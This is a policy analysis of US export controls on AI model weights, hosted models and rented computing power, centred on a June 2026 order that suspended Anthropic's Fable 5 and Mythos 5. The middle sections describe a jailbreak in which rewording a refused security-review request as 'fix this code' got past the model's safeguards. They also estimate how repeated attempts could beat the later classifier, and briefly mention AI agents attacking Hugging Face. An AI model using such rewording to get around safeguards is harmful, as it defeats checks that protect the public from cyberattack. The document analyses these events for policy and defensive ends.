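The last question can matter as much as the other four. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chip exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The chips still needed a licence, but exporters now had a realistic chance of getting one. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) included capping shipments to China and Macau at half the amount of the same product sold for use in the United States, and having an outside laboratory test every shipment.

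### Why published weights fall outside

Published software and technology are not subject to the export regulations, according to National Law Review. Information counts as published when the public can get it without restrictions on redistributing it, for example from an open website. Open model weights are therefore usually not subject to the regulations.

This exclusion makes sense for a journal article, because a licence can't keep foreigners from reading what is already in libraries. For model weights, however, it means that a developer might need a licence to send a closed model to one company in Brazil, but not to post the same files where anyone in Brazil, China or Iran can download them. Publishing the weights therefore exempts them from the controls, even though it is the least reversible kind of release.

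Whether an open-weight model counts as published, and so qualifies for the exclusion, depends on its licence, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq (2025). Weights that only approved applicants may use, as with Meta's first LLaMA, would probably not qualify. The government could also write a narrower exclusion for models. It already treats encryption software differently from other software, on the ground that the controls apply to what the software does rather than the information in it. The same reasoning could apply to weights, since people would download them mainly to run the model.

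### Whether using a hosted model is an export

With a hosted model, the dispute is about the second question, because the weights stay on the provider's servers.

Earlier BIS guidance on cloud computing supports the view that giving customers access to a hosted model is not an export. WilmerHale's law firm note *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's statement that a company providing computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". A hosted model differs somewhat from rented processors because the provider supplies the model as well as the machine, but the customer still doesn't receive a copy of the model.

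The first argument for the wider reading is that it serves the purpose of the law, because a foreign army that can query a model at will gets much of the benefit of owning it. An export also doesn't have to involve a physical object. An engineer can make one by explaining a controlled process to a foreign colleague, and a model's answer might also be an export if it contained controlled technology.

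This last point is probably right, but it would make only particular answers exports, not every use of the model. The regulations also restrict handing over a password when the exporter knows that doing so will release controlled technology, but a chatbot customer's password doesn't give access to the model's weights.

Congress has considered the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote use of technologies such as AI chips, but the bill has not become law. WilmerHale notes that BIS lobbied for it, apparently because BIS thought it needed the extra authority. The lobbying isn't conclusive, since an agency may ask for clearer powers simply to avoid a lawsuit, but together with the old guidance it makes the narrower reading the stronger one.

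The 2018 Act lets the government restrict what Americans do to support foreign weapons programmes and military intelligence, even when no controlled item crosses a border. So even if hosted use is not an export, the government could stop a provider from serving a foreign weapons laboratory. This power is much narrower than the one it claimed in its June 2026 order against Anthropic.

### Letters to a single company

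BIS can require a licence without first publishing a rule. Several parts of the regulations let it inform a company directly that a particular export needs one, usually because of an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a forbidden user or be put to a forbidden use. Lawyers call these notices "is informed" letters. A company that receives a letter and exports without the licence commits a violation, even if its competitors can still sell similar products.

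In August 2022, for example, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. BIS published general rules on advanced chips weeks later, in October. The letter to Anthropic also imposed a licence requirement on one company's products, but no general rule on hosted models followed.

BIS can issue a letter quickly and limit it to the product that causes concern. A published rule takes longer to write, and a company that sees it coming can ship as much as possible before it takes effect. These are good reasons to allow letters in an emergency.

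These reasons are weaker grounds for continuing to rely on a letter instead of a rule. The 2018 Act calls for export rules that are "transparent, predictable, and timely", and a letter to one company is timely but neither transparent nor predictable. Other developers can't tell what would lead them to receive one. The Act also exempts most export decisions from the usual requirements for public comment and court review, so the recipient has few ways to object. A letter to one developer also leaves its rivals unrestricted, so the delay may last only weeks, as the catch-up times showed.

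### The January 2025 rule on weights

The Biden administration published a general rule on model weights a week before it left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, combined worldwide chip controls with a new list entry for weights, ECCN 4E091, in which "4" stands for computers and "E" for technology.

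The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, a total that included fine-tuning but not collecting and preparing the data. BIS chose this figure because weaker models were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers, so controlling them would have achieved nothing. It expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities much easier. According to Mondaq, when BIS issued the rule, it didn't believe any existing model met the conditions.

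BIS exempted published weights. It judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks "for now", citing as examples small research groups studying safety and small companies building translation tools. It also knew of no open model above the threshold.

**The floor.** BIS saw little point in controlling a closed model if anyone could download a better one. The rule therefore exempted any model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model. If C is the computing power used to train a closed model, and F is the amount needed to match the best published one on a set of common benchmarks, the entry applied only when

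C ≥ max(10²⁶, F).

Suppose F is 8 × 10²⁵. The threshold stays at 10²⁶, so a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations is covered. If someone then publishes a model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match, the threshold rises to 3 × 10²⁶ and the closed model is no longer covered.

This was sensible because it ended the control at about the time the control stopped being useful. But BIS measured the floor in operations, although it cared about capability. If better training methods let a developer match the published model with only 5 × 10²⁵ operations, F would fall and the threshold would return to 10²⁶. The older closed model would be covered again, although anyone could still download a better one. The rule also didn't specify whose methods to assume when calculating the computing power "needed".

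Companies often fine-tune a published model and keep the result private. BIS exempted such models if the extra training used no more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 per cent of F, whichever was higher. Mondaq gives lower limits of 10²⁵ operations or 10 per cent.

**Models trained abroad.** The rule also covered closed models that foreign companies trained outside the US on advanced chips subject to US export law. BIS treated the data centre as a factory and the weights as its product. A company in Abu Dhabi that trained a model without any American staff could therefore still need a US licence to send it to Brazil. Because large training runs depended on such chips, BIS could claim jurisdiction over most of the world's closed frontier models. Open models trained on the same chips were exempt.

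According to AGORA's copy of the rule, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), BIS also added a warning sign for cloud companies. It applied when they helped to train a covered model for a company based outside both the United States and a list of favoured partners. The cloud company was then supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model.

### A covered model and an exempt one

If a developer trains a closed model with 400 billion active parameters in Virginia on 50 trillion tokens, the training takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations by the formula in the section on triggers. No published model was trained with nearly that many operations, so ECCN 4E091 applies. Whether the developer needs a licence then depends on who gets the model and how.

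| What the developer does | Result under the January 2025 rule |
|---|---|
| Stores the weights with a German company in Germany | No licence, if the storage meets security conditions |
| Stores them in Brazil with a company based in Germany | No licence, if the storage meets security conditions |
| Sends them to a Brazilian company in Brazil | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| Sends them to a Chinese company in China | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
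| Shows them to an Indian engineer on its own staff in Virginia | No licence, because the rule exempted employees of US companies |
| Lets a customer in Brazil use the model through an API | No new restriction |

Germany was one of 18 favoured partners, along with Japan, the United Kingdom and Taiwan. BIS took care to avoid disrupting American developers, many of which employ foreign researchers, by including the exemption in the fifth row. The June 2026 order had no such exemption at first, and it also covered hosted access, which the 2025 rule did not.

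Suppose another developer publishes the strongest open model so far, trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. A medical software company adds 5 × 10²⁴ operations of training on its own records and keeps the new weights private. The total of 1.55 × 10²⁶ is above both the 10²⁶ threshold and the floor, but the new model is still exempt because the extra training is only about 3 per cent of the original amount.

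If the company instead added 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, or about 17 per cent, its model would be exempt under BIS's description of the allowance but covered under Mondaq's. A company planning such a model would have needed to establish which description was correct before it started training.

### From non-enforcement to rescission

The rule never took practical effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, but days before that deadline the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS left the text in place for another 18 months (National Law Review, 2026) and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

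The new rule removed ECCN 4E091 and the claim of jurisdiction over models trained abroad. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), another law firm note, reports that the rule also ended the licence exception for favoured partners. That exception contained the security conditions for storing weights overseas, so those ended too.

Sending closed weights to an embargoed country, to a company on a government blacklist or for use in a weapons programme can still require a licence. But no published export-control entry now specifically covers a frontier model's weights because of what the model can do.

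### The November 2026 rule on rented computing power

The replacement, in force since 19 November 2026, is mainly about chips. Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced American chips could often rent them from data centres in other countries, and it was unclear whether US law forbade this.

An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies based in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS calculates a chip's processing performance by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 can do about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so it scores

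1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800.

Dividing 12 million by 15,800 gives roughly 750 H100s.

That is very little for a frontier developer. If each chip managed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 750 of them would take more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. The rule therefore restricts not only companies training the largest models but also those that want to train smaller models, distil larger ones or serve a finished model to many customers.

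WilmerHale notes that the old rule's exception for small orders allowed more than twice as much. The comparison is a little unfair because Chinese companies couldn't use that exception. It was meant for buyers in other countries, who now face no general limit on quantity.

The threshold applies to each data centre, and on WilmerHale's reading BIS adds up the use of all the companies concerned, so three Chinese customers renting 300 H100s each at the same site would together exceed it. Separate sites count as one if they share work as a single system, so the threshold should cover a company that splits a large training run between two buildings. It seems less likely to cover a company that rents 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites and runs a separate copy of a finished model at each.

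Several features make the rule stricter than a control on the original sale:

- Chips already abroad can need a licence later. If a data centre starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer.
- Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.
- Exporters have to find out how a data centre checks its customers. If it can't or won't tell them, BIS may presume that they knew about the forbidden use.
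- Indirect use counts. A start-up in a third country that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company can bring its data centre within the rule.

BIS exempts computing power used only to recommend products or content, as online shops and social networks do, if the exporter reports it. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. US-based companies that file monthly reports are exempt from this requirement. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with a separate exemption for approved companies.

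The part on indirect use is also relevant to the dispute about hosted models, because Holland & Knight quotes BIS as including customers "providing SI models" to a company from a listed country. "SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's term for AI. A developer that serves a hosted model to Chinese businesses from rented machines in Malaysia could therefore be affected, although BIS controls the machines rather than the model. The same service run from Virginia appears to fall outside this control, because the chips never left the United States.

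BIS can clearly set conditions on a chip before an American company ships it, but WilmerHale doubts that existing law lets BIS require a foreign operator to get a licence to provide computing power as a service. Classifying a change of customers as an in-country transfer avoids the old guidance only if a court accepts that the chip itself has been put to a new use.

### Why the controls moved to chips

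The weights entry would have covered few exports even if the government had enforced it. American developers had little reason to give their most valuable files to foreign companies, and a licence requirement doesn't stop theft. The rule also exempted open models, many of them Chinese, which were spreading fastest. Chips, by contrast, are hard to copy, and developers need them both to train and to run large models.

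The November rule extends a policy of restricting chip exports to China that the United States began in October 2022. BIS reported in January 2025 that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through subsidiaries in other countries. Renting chips was an even easier way around the controls, because the customer didn't have to smuggle them.

| Control on | What it can slow | What it misses |
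|---|---|---|
| Closed weights | Storage and sale of US models abroad | Theft, open models, and foreign models trained without US chips |
| Chips and rented computing power | Training large models and running them for many users | Small models, and chips made without US technology |
| Hosted access | Misuse and distillation of one provider's model | Rival providers and downloaded weights |

Of the controls in the table, only chip controls can hinder a Chinese developer building its own frontier model. This is a strong argument for them, but their record so far is mixed. Despite four years of chip controls, Chinese open-weight models have stayed roughly four to eight months behind the frontier on most measures. The gap might have been smaller without the controls, and rented chips, which the new rule targets, may be part of the reason it isn't larger.

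Industry's main objection in 2025 was to the worldwide reach of the chip rules. SIA (2025), the American semiconductor industry's trade association, complained of country-by-country quotas on a "vast array of mainstream computing products". Nvidia told FedScoop (*Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*) that the rule would weaken American competitiveness and "do nothing to enhance U.S. security". Both have an interest in selling chips, but the fear that foreign buyers will turn to other suppliers is reasonable, and the Biden administration shared part of it. Its stated aim in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) was to ensure that "the world's AI runs on American rails".

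The new rule addresses some of this criticism by dropping the quotas and focusing on Chinese use and a few countries. But it makes exporters and foreign data centres responsible for knowing who their customers' customers are. Large cloud companies can probably do this, but a smaller operator in Thailand may find it easier to turn away every customer with a Chinese connection, or to buy its next chips from China.

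Controls on computing power also don't prevent the misuse of an American model that is already dangerous, because anyone with an ordinary account on a hosted service can use the model without having any chips of their own. The weights entry didn't address this risk either, and BIS has not published a rule that does. To use export law against a particular hosted model, BIS still has to rely on a letter to the developer and a disputed reading of what counts as an export.

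## Restricting a model already in use: the June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter of this kind on 12 June 2026. It covered Fable 5, which had been open to the public for three days, and Mythos 5, the version of the same model that Anthropic gave to selected partners. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm note, describes this as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. The controls lasted 18 days. The government published neither the letter nor its reasons, so any account of the case depends on leaked copies, unnamed officials and Anthropic.

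### From release to return

Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Officials were also uneasy about who could use Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) relays a *Washington Post* report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China, and Anthropic cut it off when the government asked. According to the same report, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

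Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said it had notified the government several times and heard no objection. Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around one of Fable 5's refusals and told Anthropic.

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, about the finding. Accounts differ on how this came about. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy mentioned it on a call about something else and officials referred him to Bessent. A Politico source, cited in Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, says the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking ability of every frontier model,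 including other companies' models. At least five more companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke to Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials in three calls and argued that they had misunderstood the problem.

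Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, wherever that person was, and it made no exception for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 pm it had shut both models off for everyone, though its older models stayed available.

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June, but the talks had stalled by the next day. Lutnick first eased the controls on 26 June, allowing more than 100 US companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, which makes sense if the worry was about who might be using the model, because only Mythos 5's users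 were vetted.

### Three accounts of the reason

Bloomberg, which obtained a copy of the letter, reported that Lutnick required a licence "until further notice" and threatened civil and criminal penalties (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, The Straits Times). According to Bloomberg, he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary and only cited laws on technology that a foreign military's intelligence services could use. Reuters, which also saw a copy, reported that Lutnick named a risk of use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Miami Herald).

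The two reports are compatible. Lutnick stated the risk that the export regulations require for such a letter, but apparently didn't give the facts behind it. Neither report describes any mention of Amazon or a jailbreak.

Officials gave fuller explanations to journalists and on social media, but these sometimes differed. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the jailbreak removed the barrier between the public model and Mythos's hacking ability. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports that Sacks claimed the administration asked Amodei to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and acted "reluctantly" after Amodei refused. A source told Semafor that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos, and might have feared that the group would distil it.

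Other officials complained about Anthropic's attitude. One blamed the company's "recklessness" for the export controls (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Others told Axios that Anthropic had failed to honour the executive order of 2 June (*They screwed us*, 2026), although the review in that order is voluntary. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the release of Fable 5.

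These concerns would call for different responses. A developer can patch a jailbreak, and it can remove a suspicious partner, as Anthropic had already done. A company's dismissive manner might justify checking its claims more carefully, but it isn't a danger that an export control can reduce.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued that evening, described the jailbreak as narrow and said the company had received only verbal evidence of it. The company disagreed that such a finding should be grounds for recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and warned that the same standard would halt new releases across the industry. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the problem. A spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos when discussing the jailbreak.

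Some politicians suspected another motive. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, pointed to the administration's "hostility toward Anthropic" and its willingness to weaken export controls elsewhere. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the earlier disputes. The public record doesn't settle this, but the way the government made the decision did little to reassure doubters. On 18 June, members of the House of Representatives sent the Commerce Department a letter asking whether it had followed the legal process for consulting other agencies and the public (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

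### What the Amazon researchers found

The best outside description of Amazon's paper comes from Katie Moussouris, who specializes in how companies handle reports of software flaws and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic gave her the paper before the order and asked for her opinion. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by her company, Luta Security, she writes that she appears to be the only outside expert to have read Amazon's paper.

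Amazon's researchers collected open-source code with publicly known flaws and wrote new code with deliberate flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model to "review the code for security issues". Fable 5 refused, but it complied when they asked the models to "fix this code" instead. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing whether the repairs worked.

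Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work, not a bypass. Programmers need to be able to ask a model to repair a file and check the result, and she argues that removing this ability would make the model worse at defence. But a script that tests a repair can be close to an attack, since one way to show that a repair works is to attack the program before and after it. According to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, she told reporters that the scripts could become proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates that an attack is possible.

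Anthropic's later account was slightly less favourable to the company. On 12 June, Anthropic mentioned only that the technique had identified a few minor, previously known flaws. On 30 June, it added that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

By then the company had repeated the work with other models. It reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. All eight models it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. If this is right, Amazon's technique gave an attacker nothing they couldn't already get from an ordinary subscription to another company's model.

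These results have less independent support than the number of people who endorsed them suggests. Dozens of security professionals signed an open letter calling on the government to lift the controls. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they argued that other models had the reported abilities and that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They know the field well, but Moussouris says that her colleagues hadn't read the paper. She had, though Anthropic chose her as a reader. The signatories also wrote that AI had been producing working exploits at superhuman levels since the previous year, which is at least as good a reason to worry about the other models as to stop worrying about Fable 5.

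CAISI examined Fable 5's safeguards after the order. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and new versions of the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". This is probably the most important independent judgement in the case because CAISI is part of the department that imposed the controls, but the public has only Anthropic's account of it, without the test results.

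### The case for the order

Someone could accept all of Anthropic's test results and still support the order. Amazon's researchers used flaws they already knew about because they needed to check the model's answers. Their success on easy flaws showed that a request could get past the safeguards, but not whether the same request would uncover harder ones. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the model had to find a flaw before it could write a fix. If "fix this code" also worked on a program with a flaw that only Mythos 5 could find, Fable 5's safeguards would have failed at their main purpose.

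Anthropic asserts in its post that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but the comparison it describes covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. A tester could settle the question by trying the technique on flaws that weaker models miss. Officials couldn't have run such a test in the day between Jassy's call and the letter.

Supporters of the order can also point out that being able to withdraw a hosted model is worth much less if the provider won't do it while a serious report is under investigation. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or paused access. Anthropic needed more than two weeks to fix the problem, so a pause was the only part of the request it could have met that Friday afternoon.

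An administration official gave Axios a broader reason, saying that models at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration so that the government could first make sure its national security systems were hardened enough. It is reasonable for the government to want more time to do this.

But the order was badly suited to that aim. It took Mythos 5 away from the partners who were using it to find and repair flaws. Eighteen days is very little time to secure government computers, and the controls ended after Anthropic changed a classifier, with no public sign that the computers had been secured. The same official said other companies' models didn't reach Mythos's level. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had each led on some of CAISI's earlier tests, although Mythos 5 is a newer model and may have been further ahead.

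Restricting foreigners was also an odd way to deal with a jailbreak, because an American criminal can use the same "fix this code" prompt. The order stopped Americans only because Anthropic couldn't tell them from foreign users. Anthropic already blocked access from China, so on paper most of the foreigners newly affected were in allied countries or already in the United States. Some users in China do get around those blocks, as the thousands of fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's distillation complaint showed. This is perhaps the best argument for requiring stronger identity checks, but it does little to justify shutting out users such as a German bank.

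On the public evidence, Amazon's findings justified urgent testing and perhaps a pause of a few days for Fable 5, but not a worldwide restriction with no end date that also covered Mythos 5, whose users were meant to have its hacking abilities. The government has published no evidence of Chinese access, though secret evidence of it could change this judgement.

### Scoring a jailbreak by what it adds

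Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the jailbreak was serious, and they had no common standard for judging severity. In July, Anthropic published a draft standard, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with its Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels: none (0), low (1), medium (2), high (3) and critical (4). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

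An assessor finds the level by scoring the jailbreak on four axes and adding the scores. The last column below shows how the axes apply to Amazon's technique, based on Moussouris's description and Anthropic's tests.

| Axis | What earns a low score | What earns a high score | Amazon's technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers could already do it with existing tools | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts | None, if Anthropic's tests are right |
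| Breadth | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or kinds of attack | It worked on several flaws |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | One simple prompt is enough | A simple prompt, followed by manual steps |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public or very easy to find | Secret at first, but easy to guess, and public by 15 June |

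If the capability gain is zero, the assessor gives the jailbreak level 0 without scoring the other axes. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level, which assessors can't lower. They can raise it if they think the scores understate the danger, for example because the jailbreak revealed a severe new flaw in widely used software.

Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a component that many Java programs use to keep logs. When the flaw became public in December 2021, attackers could take over a vulnerable server by getting it to log a short piece of text. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, would be severe. A jailbreak that let a model find the same flaw today would be level 0, because every security scanner already detects it.

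This applies the concept of marginal risk to a jailbreak, and it has the same weakness as other comparisons with available models. A jailbreak that only matches the best public tools gets level 0, however dangerous those tools have become.

Amazon's technique would probably also have scored 0. But that score depends entirely on the first axis, which was the point in dispute. If an assessor thought the technique gave attackers even a small advantage, the other three scores would count, and at least two of them might be fairly high. Assessors could also disagree under the draft about whether to score the outputs researchers have already obtained or those the same prompt could produce on harder code, which was what worried officials.

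Moussouris thinks the technique is harmless, which would lower its level on the draft's scale. But she also thinks nobody can fix the behaviour without damaging the model, and under the draft, if a jailbreak exploits a basic ability and has no quick remedy, that is a reason to raise its level.

Anthropic was a party to the dispute when it wrote the draft, and the rule about capability gain closely follows the argument it had made to the government. The rule may still be right, because without it a company might have to treat every reworded request for textbook information as an emergency. Amazon, which had raised the alarm, also worked on the draft, and Anthropic invited outside criticism. Still, a developer that scores jailbreaks of its own models has an obvious incentive to find that they add no capability. A government could rely on the scale more safely if a body such as CAISI did the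 scoring, using its own set of difficult flaws.

The draft also says little about how to respond to a given score. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary countermeasures immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that criminals are already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. But the draft doesn't propose a score at which a developer should suspend a model or a government could order the suspension. Officials and Anthropic could have agreed on a score on 12 June and still disagreed about whether to take Fable 5 offline.

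### The terms of return

Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that the Commerce Department kept the right to restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. The second condition is broad enough that the department could restore them for almost any reason.

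The main technical change was the new classifier. Anthropic says it blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). In practice, attempts are unlikely to be independent, and an account that triggers the classifier dozens of times should attract attention. Anthropic also says that when an attempt does get through, the model's answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. However, the 99 per cent figure applies only to Amazon's technique and doesn't show how the classifier would handle a differently worded request.

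Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, which found the same flaws and reproduced the exploit demonstration in Anthropic's own tests, so the fix did little to keep those results from Anthropic's customers. The fix is useful mainly if the same prompt could get Fable 5 to find something that Opus 4.8 can't, and nobody had publicly established whether it could.

In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complains that the classifier's extra false alarms leave defenders with a weaker model for routine work, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5. She also expects other American developers to make their safeguards oversensitive to avoid similar orders. Anthropic has promised to reduce the false alarms, but it has a new reason to move slowly because it could lose the whole product over the next embarrassing jailbreak.

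Anthropic made four further commitments.

- Designated government partners will get early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, along with the safeguards, and Anthropic's staff will work beside the testers.
- Anthropic will quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the safeguards it builds in response.
- It will set up teams for joint research with the government and provide computing power for government tests.
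- It will work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic's commitments go further than the June executive order because they offer the safeguards for testing as well as the model. Such testing would have helped in this case, where officials had a chance to object to the release but learned of the weakness afterwards. However, the commitments set no deadlines and don't define a significant jailbreak, so Anthropic and the government could have the same argument again under the new terms.

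Anthropic does not seem to have conceded that the original finding was serious, and officials did not explain why the new classifier was enough. Some news outlets attributed the reversal to industry criticism and fear that foreign rivals would gain ground, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* notes that this is analysis, not an official explanation. Kessler told Congress in July that the restrictions were a step towards objective, government-wide standards for reviewing frontier models (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). The order would have been easier to defend if those standards had existed first.

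### Effects on customers and reactions abroad

The suspension also affected people who had never chosen Fable 5. Greenberg Traurig notes that companies had built it into internal tools, sales platforms and automated agents, some of which switched to the newest model automatically. These companies could lose the service even if all their staff were American. If Anthropic had later restored access only for US citizens, each customer would have had to check whether any foreign employee or contractor could reach the model through another program.

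A few days after the order, at the G7 summit in Évian, French President Emmanuel Macron warned of the damage if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch". Mondaq reports that he thought this would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that depend on them. Fortune (2026) called the shutdown "a wake-up call" for Europe. Amodei, who was also at the summit, urged leaders not to split over how to regulate AI.

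Nobody has shown that the order caused many foreign customers to leave. Chinese models were already popular. According to Mondaq's mid-2026 figure, they accounted for about 61 per cent of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many different models. Moving away from both the United States and China would also be difficult. Mondaq reports that the two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop frontier AI, and that many national projects elsewhere build on American or Chinese models.

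A customer can, however, download an open-weight model and keep it whatever Washington decides. A bank in Frankfurt might want a copy of GLM-5.2 as a reserve even if it thinks another shutdown is unlikely. If many customers think this way, a restriction meant to control dangerous abilities will have encouraged the use of models that nobody can switch off. The partial relief in June probably added to the concern, because it covered American organisations first. Mythos 5 was still limited to approved US institutions after Fable 5 had returned to everyone.

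In August, US senators wrote to the administration that the case raised "serious concerns about process, transparency, and strategic effect" (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). They also thought the government could not stay passive as these abilities emerged.

### Incident reports as an alternative trigger

The government learned of the jailbreak through phone calls from companies that happened to have access to senior officials. By contrast, laws in the European Union, California and New York require developers to report certain incidents by a deadline.

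| | What sets it off | Deadline | Can the recipient stop the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | A serious incident, such as a death or a serious breach of cybersecurity | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Yes, since August 2026 |
| California | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No |
| New York, from January 2027 | Similar to California | 72 hours | No |
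| The June 2026 order | Calls from Amazon and other companies | None, but the letter came about a day after Jassy's call | Yes, through export law |

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code of practice sets deadlines for the first report, with more detailed reports to follow. Developers that have signed the code have two days if a model is involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights, ten days for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

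California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrower. It covers theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, or loss of control over the model only if this causes death or injury. It also covers actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. Members of the public can also report incidents.

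None of these duties would clearly have applied to Amazon's finding. The researchers hurt nobody, stole nothing and tested the model on their own collection of code. Their jailbreak showed that harm might be possible, but most of the duties apply only after harm or a breach has occurred. California's law might not even cover the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which injured no one, unless officials decided that the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes.

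The deadlines would also have been too slow for officials who believed they faced an emergency. If Anthropic learned of the jailbreak on 11 June, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 14 June, two days after the order. A 15-day deadline would have expired on 26 June, when the government was already restoring access to Mythos 5. Only California's 24-hour rule comes close to the pace of events, and it applies only when someone is in imminent physical danger.

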